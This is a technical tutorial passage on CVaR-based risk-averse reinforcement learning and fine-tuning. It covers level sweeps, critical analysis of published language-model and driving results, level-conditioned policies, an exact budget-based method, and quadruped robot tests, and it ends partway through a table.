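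All policies should face the same test conditions. In the driving game, the lead car chooses its actions without reacting to the agent, so a designer can replay the same sequences for each policy. This reduces the risk that one policy scores better just because the lead car braked hard less often. One set of episodes is also enough for all evaluation levels, because the designer can sort the returns once and average a different fraction of them for each level.

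### A cross-table for language models

Scoring every policy at every level produces a table with training levels in the rows and evaluation levels in the columns. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* contains such a table for Pythia-70M, a small language model with about 70 million parameters. The fixed-level models in the table were trained with the method of Chaudhary and colleagues, which gradually lowers the training level to the target.

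The first benchmark, Safe-RLHF, contains prompts that may lead to harmful answers. Another model scores each response, with higher scores meaning less harm. In the second benchmark, IMDB, the model completes film reviews, and the score is a classifier's probability that the text is positive. For each test prompt, the researchers sampled 64 responses and averaged the lowest scores, for example the lowest 13 at an evaluation level of 0.2. The tables give averages over prompts and five seeds.

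Scores on Safe-RLHF:

| Training level | Evaluated at 0.2 | At 0.4 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| 0.3 | 7.01 | 8.72 | 8.90 | 9.12 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 7.49 | 8.87 | 9.10 |
| 0.7 | 5.47 | 6.85 | 8.78 | 9.16 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |

Scores on IMDB:

| Training level | Evaluated at 0.2 | At 0.4 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
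| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The right way to compare models is down a column, because the increase in α alone makes scores rise from left to right in every row.

On Safe-RLHF, training at 0.1 instead of 0.9 raises the score at an evaluation level of 0.2 from 5.57 to 8.48. It seems to do no harm at 0.8, where the score also rises, from 8.74 to 9.14. The same change appears to involve a trade-off on IMDB, where it raises the score at 0.2 from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowers the score at 0.8 from 0.89 to 0.79.

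The Safe-RLHF result isn't good evidence that a model can be made more cautious without performing worse. A model trained at level 0.9 should do well at 0.8 because the two objectives are so similar. If a model trained at 0.1 does better at 0.8, training at 0.9 probably didn't find a very good policy.

The score also measures only harm, so a language model that politely refused every request might do very well at all four levels. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* warns that excessive caution can make a model less helpful, but these scores don't measure helpfulness. The table also has no column for a level of 1, which would show the ordinary mean.

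### What the noise permits

On Safe-RLHF, the standard deviations are around 0.2. If they measure variation across the five seeds, the gain of 2.91 at an evaluation level of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.14 and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

On IMDB, the standard deviations are near 0.25, which is large for a score between 0 and 1. The gain of 0.37 at 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.16 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.74. This suggests that stricter training helps the worst reviews, but the size of the gain is uncertain. At 0.8, the interval runs from a loss of 0.47 to a gain of 0.27, so the table doesn't show whether stricter training lowers the score there. If the true loss were 0.10, a designer would need about 100 seeds at each level for an 80% chance of detecting it.

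It is also doubtful that the standard deviations measure differences between seeds. The model trained at 0.9 scores 0.89 ± 0.26 at an evaluation level of 0.8. Five scores that can't exceed 1 and average 0.89 have a standard deviation of about 0.25 only if four are almost exactly 1 and the fifth is about 0.45, which is lower than the model's score of 0.57 before any fine-tuning. Either one run in five scored far below the others, or the standard deviation measures something else, such as differences between prompts. Publishing each seed's score would settle the question.

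The averages don't fit together either. For the IMDB model trained at 0.9, the worst 13 of 64 responses average 0.29. Even if all the others scored a perfect 1, the worst 52 would average only

(13 × 0.29 + 39 × 1) / 52 = 0.82

but the table gives 0.89. Safe-RLHF has a similar problem. For the model trained at 0.7, the averages imply that the responses ranked 27th to 39th from the bottom score 12.6 and those ranked 40th to 52nd score 10.3, although the second group should be at least as good as the first. It is unclear what caused these mismatches. They can't arise, apart from rounding, if the scores at all levels come from the same responses.

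The tables for larger models shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because their scores differ from the small model's by nearly constant amounts, which would be very unlikely if the models had been trained separately. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, all twenty fixed-level scores on Safe-RLHF are exactly 0.05 higher than the small model's, and all twenty on IMDB are exactly 0.01 higher. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores on Safe-RLHF are all 0.11 or 0.12 higher.

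The direction of these gains and losses is still plausible, because policies trained at lower levels should do better in the tail. But a designer shouldn't use their sizes to choose a level.

The check on the averages is useful in any sweep. If α₁ and α₂ are two evaluation levels, with α₂ the larger, the episodes between them have an average return of

(α₂ CVaR_α₂ − α₁ CVaR_α₁) / (α₂ − α₁)

This average should rise from one pair of neighbouring levels to the next and never exceed the highest possible return. If either condition fails, the scoring has an error or the columns come from different episodes.

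### Plotting the mean against CVaR

The cross-table is hard to read when it contains many levels and seeds. A plot of CVaR against the mean makes the choice clearer. Policies A, B and C from the section on catastrophes can serve as an example, along with a new policy D that always returns 9.5.

| Policy | Mean | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10.96 | −8.8 |
| C | 10.5 | 9 |
| D | 9.5 | 9.5 |

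A is better than D on both measures, so the designer can discard D. The other three form the Pareto frontier, which means that switching from one to another improves one measure but worsens the other. Moving from A to C raises the mean by 0.5 points and lowers CVaR by 1 point. Moving from C to B raises the mean by another 0.46 points but lowers CVaR by 17.8, so a designer who would accept the first trade might well reject the second.

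The evaluation level has to be the same for every point. If the designer scored each policy at its own training level, 0.05 for A and 0.6 for B, B would have a CVaR of 10.27 and would look better than A on both measures.

The plot should show each seed as a separate point, because averaging a successful run with a collapsed one gives a point that matches neither policy. CVaR estimates are also usually noisier than estimates of the mean, so two policies may swap ranks on CVaR when the designer retests them. It is safer to discard a policy only if it is worse than another on both mean and CVaR by more than the estimation error, and to run more test episodes for close cases.

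The best score in a sweep is usually too high, for the same reason that the best score among several versions of one policy is. For example, the IMDB scores at an evaluation level of 0.6 range from 0.69 to 0.79, and each has a standard error of about 0.11 if the standard deviations reflect differences between seeds. Even if the five training levels were equally good, the highest of the five scores would be expected to exceed the true value by about 0.13. The scores of 0.79 at training levels of 0.3 and 0.5 are therefore no evidence that those levels are better.

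*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* includes a baseline that picks the best of the five fixed-level models for each evaluation level. The baseline's scores are the highest values in each column, so they have this upward bias.

Testing the chosen policy on fresh episodes gives an unbiased score for that policy, but doesn't show that its CVaR level is better than the others, because the policy may have had a lucky seed. A claim about the level requires new training runs. Someone who will deploy one particular policy mainly needs the fresh episodes, while someone who plans to retrain regularly needs both.

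### Over-caution or failed training

If a policy trained at a small α performs much worse on average than policies trained at larger α, the level may be too strict for the task, or training may have failed to find a good policy at that level. Performance alone may not show which problem occurred, and the two have different remedies.

A simple test of training is to compare the CVaR of the risk-averse and risk-neutral policies at the level used for training. If the risk-averse policy has a lower CVaR, training failed, since a policy with a better value of the objective was available. If it has a higher CVaR and a much lower mean, training may have produced the tradeoff the designer asked for.

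In the driving game of Greenberg and colleagues, the agent has to follow a lead car closely without hitting it, but sees that car's position 0.7 seconds late. The agent earns rewards for staying close behind, matching speed, accelerating smoothly, and keeping to the lane and the road. A collision carries a large penalty.

The standard CVaR policy gradient learned to stay very far behind. As the first section noted, this policy had a lower CVaR at 0.01 than the risk-neutral one, so training had failed. A designer who saw only this policy might mistake its caution for the effect of a level of 0.01 and decide to raise α. Annealing with harder sampled conditions, at the same target of 0.01, produced a policy that kept a moderate gap and used the accelerator and brake less. It avoided the risk-neutral policy's rare collisions without falling as far behind as the standard one.

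In the server task, each episode is one hour in which an agent rents between three and ten servers to answer user requests. About three requests arrive per second, and a server takes one second on average to handle each. Once a minute, the agent can add or remove a server, and a new one takes two minutes to start. The agent loses 2 points per second for each server it rents and 1 point for each second that a user waits. About once in 72 episodes, demand suddenly doubles and then returns to normal over several minutes.

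The risk-neutral agent normally kept four servers and added more when demand peaked. The agent trained with the standard CVaR policy gradient kept eight at all times. The agent trained by annealing with harder conditions kept five and added more during peaks. Greenberg and colleagues report the cost differences as percentages, so the values below are scaled to risk-neutral costs of 100.

| Training method | Usual number of servers | Mean cost | CVaR cost at 0.01 |
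|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR policy gradient, fixed level | 8 | about 160 | about 67 |
| Annealing with harder sampled conditions | 5 | 107 | 56 |

The agent with eight servers passes the simple test. Its worst episodes cost a third less than those of the risk-neutral agent, but its average cost is 60% higher. The agent with five servers has lower costs than the eight-server agent on both measures at the same α of 0.01, so the protection the designer requested didn't require eight servers or such a large increase in average cost. The five-server agent also has lower costs whether or not a peak occurs.

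Even at such a strict level, permanent spare capacity isn't the best protection, because the agent loses points for every server it runs. Peaks occur in about 1.4% of episodes, so the worst 1% probably consists almost entirely of episodes with peaks. The agent can't predict a peak, so it also loses points for its usual servers throughout those episodes. It loses 57,600 points per hour with eight servers, compared with 36,000 with five. With five servers, a queue grows by about one request per second at first when demand doubles, but adding servers for a few minutes loses fewer points than running three extra ones for the whole hour.

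Passing the simple test rules out only one kind of failure. The stuck agent in the guarded maze also passes it, although the long route was better on both measures.

When a policy trained at one level has a low mean return, a designer should search for another policy with at least the same CVaR at that level and a higher mean. It might come from another seed, a neighbouring level or another training method. If one exists, the first policy isn't the best that the level can produce. If a reasonable search finds none, the low mean is more likely to result from the level itself, and raising α is a sensible response if the mean is too low.

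In the server task, when Greenberg and colleagues set the sampler to base its harder conditions on the worst 30% of episodes instead of the usual 20%, it no longer produced enough difficult episodes and training failed. The same change made little difference in the maze and the driving game. If a designer changes such settings together with α, the designer can't tell from the sweep which one caused a change in behaviour.

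Training over too wide a range of environments is another possible cause. Xie and colleagues point out that it can make a policy overly conservative, and that the policy may do worse in all of them. If a robot trains for peg sizes it will never meet, narrowing the range may help more than raising α. Their method reduces some of the uncertainty while the robot is working. After a few movements, the robot can learn how strongly its motors respond, but it can't learn the peg's size without trying to insert it, so only the uncertainty about size still calls for caution.

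### What a sweep leaves open

A sweep can help find the training level that gives the best results at a given evaluation level, but the designer has to choose the evaluation level on other grounds. Ranking policies by CVaR at 0.05 favours training levels close to 0.05, while ranking by CVaR at 0.2 favours milder ones. Plots at two or three evaluation levels show whether the choice of policy depends on the evaluation level. If the same policy ranks first in all of them, the choice of evaluation level needs less justification.

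The plot also doesn't show which trade-off is acceptable. In the server task, annealing with harder conditions reduced the CVaR cost by 44% compared with the risk-neutral agent and raised the mean cost by 7%. A company that pays for the servers and a customer who needs an urgent answer could reasonably disagree about whether that is worthwhile. The trade-off also depends on the penalties set in the simulator. If the penalty for each second of waiting were 10 instead of 1, every point on the plot would move, and the number of servers that minimizes cost would probably rise.

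*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* mentions research that estimates α from people's choices, which could help with this question. But estimating how cautious people are in an experiment isn't the same as getting their consent to a particular risk.

Harms missing from the simulator are a harder problem because they can reverse the ranking. The server simulator includes sudden peaks but no broken servers. If three servers failed at once, the agent with eight would still have five, enough for ordinary demand. The agent with five would have two and couldn't keep up until replacements started. The policy that looked wasteful in the sweep might then be the better one. In the driving game, a larger gap might help with a hazard the simulator leaves out, such as an object falling from the lead car.

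This is a reason to keep the discarded policies until the designer has tested them under faults that weren't part of training. It doesn't justify eight servers or an excessive gap, because spare capacity is only one possible defence and the simulator gives no evidence about how well it works. If one of the discarded policies does much better under those faults, the designer should add them to the simulator and run the sweep again.

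## Training one policy for many levels

A sweep produces a separate policy for each level, so a designer who later wants a level in between has to train again. A level-conditioned policy takes α as an input alongside the state, so the designer can train it once and choose α afterwards. The policy π(a | s, α) gives the probability of action a in state s when the chosen level is α.

Training maximizes CVaR averaged over levels:

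E_{α ~ p} [ CVaR_α(R_α) ]

Here R_α is the policy's return when given α, and p is the distribution of levels sampled in training. One update goes as follows.

1. Draw a level α from p.
2. Give α to the policy and run episodes, keeping α fixed within each episode.
3. Compute the CVaR loss at that α.
4. Update the parameters, which all the levels share.

A perfectly flexible policy could reach the best CVaR at every level, because its behaviour at level 0.1 wouldn't restrict its behaviour at level 0.9. A real network has limited capacity, so improving its CVaR at one level can worsen it at another. The designer can choose a specific level after training, but still has to choose the range of levels beforehand.

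### A driving policy with adjustable caution

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, built an early version for simulated driving. One network, the critic, predicts the mean Q and standard deviation σ of the return still to come. A second network, the actor, chooses the car's acceleration. Both receive α, which training draws uniformly between 0.01 and 1 at the start of each episode. The actor learns to maximize the CVaR of the predicted return. If that return is normally distributed,

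CVaR_α = Q − σ φ(z) / α

where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density.

The car had to turn left across oncoming traffic or merge onto a highway. Other drivers might yield, ignore the car or accelerate as it approached. The car lost 50 points for a collision and got none for an unfinished manoeuvre. If it finished, it got more points the sooner it did so. Tang and colleagues then tested the policy 100 times in each of six kinds of faster or denser traffic. The last row of the table shows DDPG, a standard method of similar design that maximizes mean return.

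| Setting of α | Level implied by the printed formula | Left turn: collisions | Merge: collisions | Merge: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 0% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0% | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0% | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0–3% | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 15–26% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 1 | 6–20% | 1–5% | 95–99% |

The second column is needed because the paper prints the penalty as φ(α)/Φ(α), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula has α where z belongs, so it gives the correct penalty for level Φ(α) instead of level α. If the code matches the paper, the setting of 0.02 trained the car for roughly the worst half of outcomes. The results still show that one network can learn a range of behaviour, but they give little evidence about behaviour at a true level of 0.02.

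The stricter settings prevented collisions in the left turn without reducing the number of completed turns, but in the merge they mostly kept the car from merging. Success rates in the merge did not stay high at settings of 0.3 and below, although Tang and colleagues write that they did. In the original traffic, the policy had completed every merge at the same settings, so a designer who had fixed α at 0.02 would have discovered the problem only after the traffic changed. With a level-conditioned policy, the user could raise the setting to 0.6 without retraining and complete most of the merges with few collisions.

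The results are less convincing at the least risk-averse setting, 1, where the policy collided in 15% of left turns in the original traffic, while DDPG had no collisions. Sharing one network between levels may have hurt performance, or the policy may have learned to turn faster at the risk of more collisions. Collision rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The policy also worked to some extent in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, without further training. Left-turn collisions rose from 0% at a setting of 0.2 to 24% at 0.5 and 42% at 1. The mathematical support is weaker, because the proof behind the update assumes that an action always leads to the same next state, but the drivers in the simulator are unpredictable.

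Robotics researchers have since extended the idea. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi and colleagues (2021) trained a navigation policy on uniformly drawn CVaR levels and on a second family of risk measures. Yoo, Park and Woo (2024) replaced the uniform draws with a network that proposes varied risk measures.

### A language model that takes α as an input

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* applies the idea to text. For each prompt x, the model generates several responses. The score G of each response is the output of a reward model minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the original model. The objective is the CVaR of G over the responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts and levels.

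The method uses the η formula from the first section instead of sorting the responses and discarding the best ones. A small network predicts the threshold η(x, α) from the prompt x and the level α.

1. Draw 8 prompts, and for each one draw a level from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with equal probability.
2. Generate 32 responses to each prompt at its level and compute their scores.
3. Give each response the value η − (η − G)⁺/α.
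4. Adjust the threshold in proportion to 1 − (share of responses below η)/α.
5. Adjust the language model to make high-value responses more probable, with a small correction because the penalty for departing from the original model also changes.

Step 4 moves the threshold η towards the α-quantile. At α = 0.1, if 8 of the 32 responses lie below η, the factor is 1 − 0.25/0.1 = −1.5 and the threshold falls. If only one lies below, the factor is about 0.7 and the threshold rises. In step 3, every response above the threshold has the same value, η. With a threshold of 5, a response that scores 3 has a value of 1 at α = 0.5 and −15 at α = 0.1.

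The learned threshold η can combine information from many prompts, whereas a quantile computed from 32 responses at α = 0.1 depends on only three or four of those responses. Learning the threshold doesn't remove blindness to success, however. If the worst responses all have the same reward and η settles at that reward, good and bad responses have the same value.

The researchers compared three ways to give α to the language model:

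- **Prompt.** A sentence before the prompt states α and explains that lower values mean stricter safety. The model then trains with this sentence in place.
- **Output layer.** The level changes the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next word.
- **Attention.** The level changes the layers that combine information from different parts of the text.

The second and third methods freeze the original weights W and add five trainable corrections:

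W(α) = W + c Σ_k m_k(α) B_k A_k

Each product B_k A_k is a correction with few parameters, and c is a constant. A small network turns α into five weights m_k(α) that sum to 1. The model can therefore blend the corrections differently at α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, and the blend can change unevenly between those levels.

For Pythia-70M, attention conditioning adds 1.05% more parameters and takes about 8% longer per update than training at one fixed level. Output-layer conditioning adds 2.89% more parameters and takes 15% longer. If all the methods need the same number of updates, training one attention-conditioned model takes about as much compute as training one fixed-level model, while training a separate model for each of five levels takes nearly five times as much. Attention conditioning scored slightly better than output-layer conditioning, and both scored better than training with the level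 in the prompt.

### Levels left out of training

The researchers tested the attention-conditioned model at levels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, none of which it had seen in training. The next table shows its scores on the Safe-RLHF benchmark, with one column for the CVaR at each level. Higher scores mean less harm.

| Model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
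| Original model with α in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Blend of two fixed-level models | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
| Level-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Separate model trained at each test level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |

The conditioned model nearly matches the separately trained ones. The gaps, at most 0.04 here and 0.03 on the film-review benchmark IMDB, are far smaller than the reported standard deviations.

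Prompting an untrained model improved its scores, but they remained far below those of the trained models. A small model can't be expected to follow an instruction about the worst 20% of its responses if it has never learned what the tail of a distribution is.

Blending averages the next-word scores of two fixed-level models, so a response that is rare in both stays rare. Suppose a cautious model nearly always refuses, a bold one nearly always complies, and each gives a balanced answer 1% of the time. An equal blend gives the balanced answer only about 5% of the time, even if that answer is the best response at the level in between.

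Conditioning is useful only when different levels require different behaviour. The near-match on Safe-RLHF is therefore weak evidence for conditioning. The fixed-level model trained at 0.1, whose scores appear in the previous section, is within 0.06 of the conditioned model in every column, so a designer could have used it at all four levels. IMDB provides better evidence, since at an evaluation level of 0.8 the conditioned model scores 0.90 and the model trained at 0.1 scores 0.79.

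The comparison also changes both the training method and whether levels share a model, because the separate models in the table use the older method of Chaudhary and colleagues, which discards responses outside the tail. Separate models that the researchers trained with the learned threshold usually did better than the older ones, and the conditioned model was slightly behind both. This is better evidence about the effect of sharing a model, which appears to reduce performance only slightly at the five training levels.

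Another comparison varied the number of corrections. When there is only one correction, its weight is always 1, so α can't change the model's behaviour. That model scored lower than the one with five corrections at all four evaluation levels, by 7.34 to 8.54 at 0.2 and by about 0.5 at the other three. Part of the gap may come from having fewer trainable parameters. Going from 5 to 16 corrections made almost no difference, and 32 did slightly worse.

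All these scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, so a model could score well by exploiting their errors. The researchers did not have people rate the responses, but as a partial check they used a larger language model to compare them. On Safe-RLHF, it chose the separately trained models' responses over the conditioned model's in 52% to 56% of comparisons, which is consistent with a small loss in quality from sharing one model across levels.

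### What the interpolation bound guarantees

The paper also proves a bound on performance at untrained levels. Suppose that the conditioned policy is within ε of the best achievable CVaR at every training level, and let h be the largest gap between neighbouring training levels. Then at any level in the range, the policy falls short of the best achievable CVaR by at most

ε + 2Lh

The constant L limits how quickly CVaR can change with α. Between an untrained level and the nearest trained one, the best achievable CVaR and the policy's own CVaR each change by at most Lh. The proof combines these two bounds with the fact that the policy is within ε of the best at the trained level.

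The constant is

L = [ D + βK + DK/2 ] / α_min

where D is the range of possible scores, α_min is the smallest level, and K limits how quickly the logarithms of the policy's probabilities change with α.

For the grid from 0.1 to 0.9, h is 0.2. Even if the policy ignored α, so that K = 0, L would be 10D and the second term of the bound would be 4D. No policy can fall short by more than D, so the bound gives no useful guarantee here. The nearest training level is at most h/2 away, which halves the term to 2D, but this is still more than D. The good results between training levels are therefore an experimental finding. The bound mainly shows that wide gaps, small levels and abrupt changes in behaviour make interpolation harder.

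The value of ε is also unknown. The paper's convergence theorem shows only that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, and a collapsed policy can be such a point.

Abrupt changes can be a problem even when the best CVaR changes smoothly. Policy A from the section on catastrophes always returns 10, and policy B returns 12 except for a 2% chance of −40. They tie at α = 0.52 with a CVaR of 10. A conditioned policy that moves smoothly from A to B might choose each half of the time near the tie. Its tail would then contain a 1% chance of −40, a 50% chance of 10 and a 1% chance of 12, so

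CVaR = (0.01 × (−40) + 0.5 × 10 + 0.01 × 12) / 0.52 = 9.1

The mixture is worse than either policy, so training at levels on both sides of the switch, as in a sweep, is not enough. The designer should also test the policy at levels in between.

An experiment with coarser grids was inconclusive about how much grid spacing matters in practice. Training at only 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 lowered the Safe-RLHF scores by 0.02 to 0.05, well within the noise. Training at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 lowered the score at 0.8 by 0.18. A drop is plausible there because 0.8 is outside the training range, but this one is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference.

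### Why small levels need a finer grid

The slope formula from the previous section, (VaR_α − CVaR_α) / α, follows from the integral definition of CVaR. Multiplying that definition by α gives

α CVaR_α = ∫₀^α VaR_β dβ

Differentiating both sides with respect to α gives

CVaR_α + α × slope = VaR_α

which rearranges to the formula. For the exponential tail with a scale of 10, the slope is 50 at α = 0.2 and 10,000 at α = 0.001. To keep CVaR from changing by more than one point between neighbouring levels, each level can be at most about 10.5% larger than the one below. Covering the range from 0.001 to 0.2 takes 53 such steps. An evenly spaced grid would need the smallest gap everywhere, which means about 1,900 steps.

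A fine grid doesn't help with levels below its lowest point. At α = 0.1, the average return of the worst 0.1% of episodes has a weight of only 1% in CVaR. If B's disaster rate were 0.001 instead of 0.02, its CVaR would be 11.48 at α = 0.1 and −40 at α = 0.001. A policy that always returns 11.4 would be slightly worse than B at α = 0.1 but about 51 points better at α = 0.001.

The language-model results provide almost no evidence about a level of 0.001. With 32 responses per prompt, training would include a response from the worst 0.1% for about one prompt in 31. A user can enter 0.001, but the resulting blend of corrections would be extrapolated from 0.1.

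### How training divides learning between levels

The training distribution determines how often the policy trains near each level. Tang and colleagues trained for 5,000 episodes with levels drawn uniformly between 0.01 and 1, so only about 50 episodes had a level below 0.02 and about 450 had one below 0.1. The policy's behaviour at 0.02 must have come largely from training at milder levels. Drawing the logarithm of α uniformly over the same range would put half of the episodes below 0.1.

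Training more often at small levels also makes updates noisier. A response below the threshold enters the loss with a factor of 1/α, which is 10 at α = 0.1 and 1.1 at α = 0.9. This factor makes up for the smaller number of such responses on average, but it doesn't remove the extra randomness. When the threshold is at the true quantile, the factor in the threshold's update has variance (1 − α)/(αN) for N responses, which is 81 times as large at α = 0.1 as at α = 0.9. Because the levels share parameters, noise from small levels can also disrupt learning at large ones.

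The 1/α factor also affects how a policy compromises between levels. A network too small to tell levels apart must choose either A or B for all of them. With B's disaster rate at 2%, choosing A gains 18.8 points of CVaR at α = 0.05 and loses 0.96 at α = 1. If training draws only these two levels, the network should choose A once 5% of the draws are at 0.05, so training at the ordinary mean 95% of the time doesn't necessarily make the policy mostly risk-neutral.

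Multiplying the loss by α removes this imbalance. The best policy at each level stays the same, but the gain from A at 0.05 becomes 0.94. The network then chooses A only if at least about half of the draws are at 0.05. Neither weighting is always correct. If users will mostly choose strict levels, the designer may want those levels to dominate.

Training on many levels might also help prevent collapse. When a flat tail removes the gradient at strict levels, the mild levels still provide one, and some of what the policy learns there carries over to the strict levels through the shared parameters. Unlike annealing, this method keeps training on the mild levels throughout. But the shared parameters could also carry over the risky strategy that made annealing alone fail in the guarded maze. The experiments above don't test either effect.

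### Checking the response to α

A policy can take α as an input without changing its behavior in response, or it can change in the wrong direction. The designer can check for this by varying the input while keeping the evaluation level and test conditions the same. The inputs should include levels the policy was not trained on.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* does this on Safe-RLHF with the evaluation level fixed at 0.2:

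| Input α | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.2 | 8.42 | 8.55 | 8.48 | 7.85 | 7.12 | 6.12 |

If the policy is optimal at every level, CVaR at 0.2 is highest when the input is 0.2, because any other input makes the policy optimize a different tail. An ideal policy should therefore produce a rise like the one from 0.12 to 0.16, which the paper treats as a small fluctuation in an overall monotonic trend. A better test is whether the score peaks near the matching input, as it does here.

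Other measures needn't change steadily with the input, even for an ideal policy. Training at 0.5 ignores the best half of episodes, so the mean could be lower at an input of 0.5 than at 0.4. In the CARLA merge, the car completed 83% of merges at a setting of 0.2, 89% at 0.5 and 76% at 1, because cautious cars sometimes failed to merge and less cautious ones crashed. A designer should look at collisions and unfinished manoeuvres separately, and investigate any reversal larger than the noise.

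The conditioned model's IMDB scores have the same kind of inconsistency as the fixed-level scores in the previous section. Its CVaR of 0.90 at an input and evaluation level of 0.8 is possible only if the lowest 20% of responses (13 of 64) average at least 0.60. But with the evaluation level fixed at 0.2, the score had already fallen to 0.50 at an input of 0.46. If it kept falling, as the paper's description of the trend implies, it would be below 0.50 at an input of 0.8. The near-match between conditioned and separate models therefore needs independent replication.

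### Solving for every level at once

An exact alternative for small problems with known probabilities needs no grid of levels. Wang and colleagues describe it for episodes of fixed length, building on work by Bäuerle and Ott (2011). The agent starts with a budget b, a target for the total return, and subtracts each reward as it arrives. The agent's full state consists of the ordinary state s and the remaining budget.

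Let V(b) be the smallest expected shortfall that any policy can achieve from the start:

V(b) = min over policies of E[(b − R)⁺]

The best achievable CVaR at level α is

max over b of { b − V(b)/α }

This is the η formula with the best policy substituted in. V doesn't depend on the level α, so the designer can solve for V once and use it for every level.

The solution works backwards from the end of the episode, where the shortfall is the remaining budget if positive and zero otherwise. At each earlier step, the agent chooses the action that minimizes the expected shortfall from the next state, with the budget reduced by the reward.

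Suppose an episode has two steps. In the first, the agent gets 0 or 10 points with equal probability. In the second, the agent can take 4 points or gamble, winning 10 with probability 0.8 and losing 10 with probability 0.2.

Let c be the budget left before the second step. Taking the 4 points leaves a shortfall of (c − 4)⁺, while gambling leaves an expected shortfall of 0.8 (c − 10)⁺ + 0.2 (c + 10)⁺. The two are equal at c = 7.5, so the agent should gamble only if more than 7.5 points remain. Averaging over the coin gives V(b) for any starting budget b. The table shows the four budgets that matter.

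| Budget b | V(b) | b − V(b)/α at α = 0.2 | At α = 0.7 | At α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | **4** | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 14 | 4 | −6 | **8.3** | 10 |
| 20 | 9 | −25 | 7.1 | **11** |

The best budget is 4 at α = 0.2, where the agent never gambles, and 20 at α = 1, where it always gambles. At α = 0.7 the best budget is 14. If the coin gives 0, all 14 points remain and the agent gambles. If the coin gives 10, only 4 remain and the agent takes the sure points.

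A policy that accounts only for future return can't learn this rule. At α = 0.7, the gamble on its own has a CVaR of 4.3, so such a policy would gamble whichever way the coin landed, and its whole-episode CVaR would be 7.1 instead of 8.3. Tang and colleagues' driving policy has this limitation, as does any method that chooses each action by applying α to a learned return distribution.

The main drawback is the larger state. If budgets range over 200 points in steps of one point, the table of values is 200 times as large. A disaster scored at −100,000 would need a far longer table or coarser steps. Coarse steps do the most harm at small levels, because the formula divides any error in V by α. An error of 0.01 points in V changes the CVaR by 0.1 at α = 0.1 and by 10 at α = 0.001.

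The method also doesn't reduce the need for data. If the agent has to learn the probabilities from experience, the lower bound of Wang and colleagues still applies, and smaller levels need more episodes. One value function covers every level, but the data may be good enough to use it only at larger levels.

For larger problems, a designer could train a neural network that takes the remaining budget as input instead of α. The loss (b − R)⁺ has no 1/α factor, so strict levels wouldn't dominate the updates in the same way. After training, the designer would estimate V(b) from test episodes at many starting budgets and look up the best budget for each level. Dividing by α would still magnify errors in those estimates. The experiments above didn't include this method.

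## Adjusting the level after deployment

A designer who has trained several policies at different levels, or one policy that takes the level as an input, can change α while the system is in use. This is useful if no single level suits every environment the system has to work in. The designer then also needs a way to set the level, such as an operator's decision or a rule based on the returns the system earns or a signal in its current state.

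### Six policies in eight altered simulations

Zeng and Dixit tested whether the best level depends on the environment. They trained six policies for a four-legged robot on simulated flat ground. Five used a CVaR constraint, at levels of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the sixth was a risk-neutral baseline. Training one policy took about 15 minutes with 2,048 simulated robots. They repeated the training with ten random seeds per level and tested every policy in eight altered simulations.

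| Change to the simulation | Best level |
|---|---|
| Drifting error in the measured velocity | 0.05 |
| Joint commands arrive 0.05 seconds late | 0.05 |
| Rough ground, with height differences of up to 10 cm | 0.05 |
| A random push every five seconds | 0.05 |
| Friction varies | 0.25 |
| Old sensor readings often replace current ones | 0.25 |
| Strength of the joint response varies widely | baseline |
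| A slope of 20 degrees | baseline |

In the first two simulations, the policy at 0.05 had nearly twice the baseline's mean return and nearly twice its CVaR. When failures are common, a cautious policy can raise the mean by avoiding them.

Zeng and Dixit say that the baseline did best in the last two simulations because those were closest to the training conditions. This explanation is plausible for the joint response, which also varied in training, though over a narrower range. It is less convincing for the 20-degree slope, because the robots had trained on flat ground. A designer would have struggled to predict the best level from how unfamiliar each change looked.

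### Flat ground, a ramp and grass

Zeng and Dixit then tested three of the policies on a real Unitree Go2 robot. It walked back and forth on flat ground, crossed a ramp at 0.7 metres per second, and walked on turf ("grass" in the paper) that hid soft cones 11 cm high. A trial on the turf succeeded if the robot followed its commands and stayed on its feet for 80 seconds.

| Terrain | Policy | Success | Reward per second |
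|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.05 | 100% | 1.05 |
| Flat | 0.25 | 100% | 1.31 |
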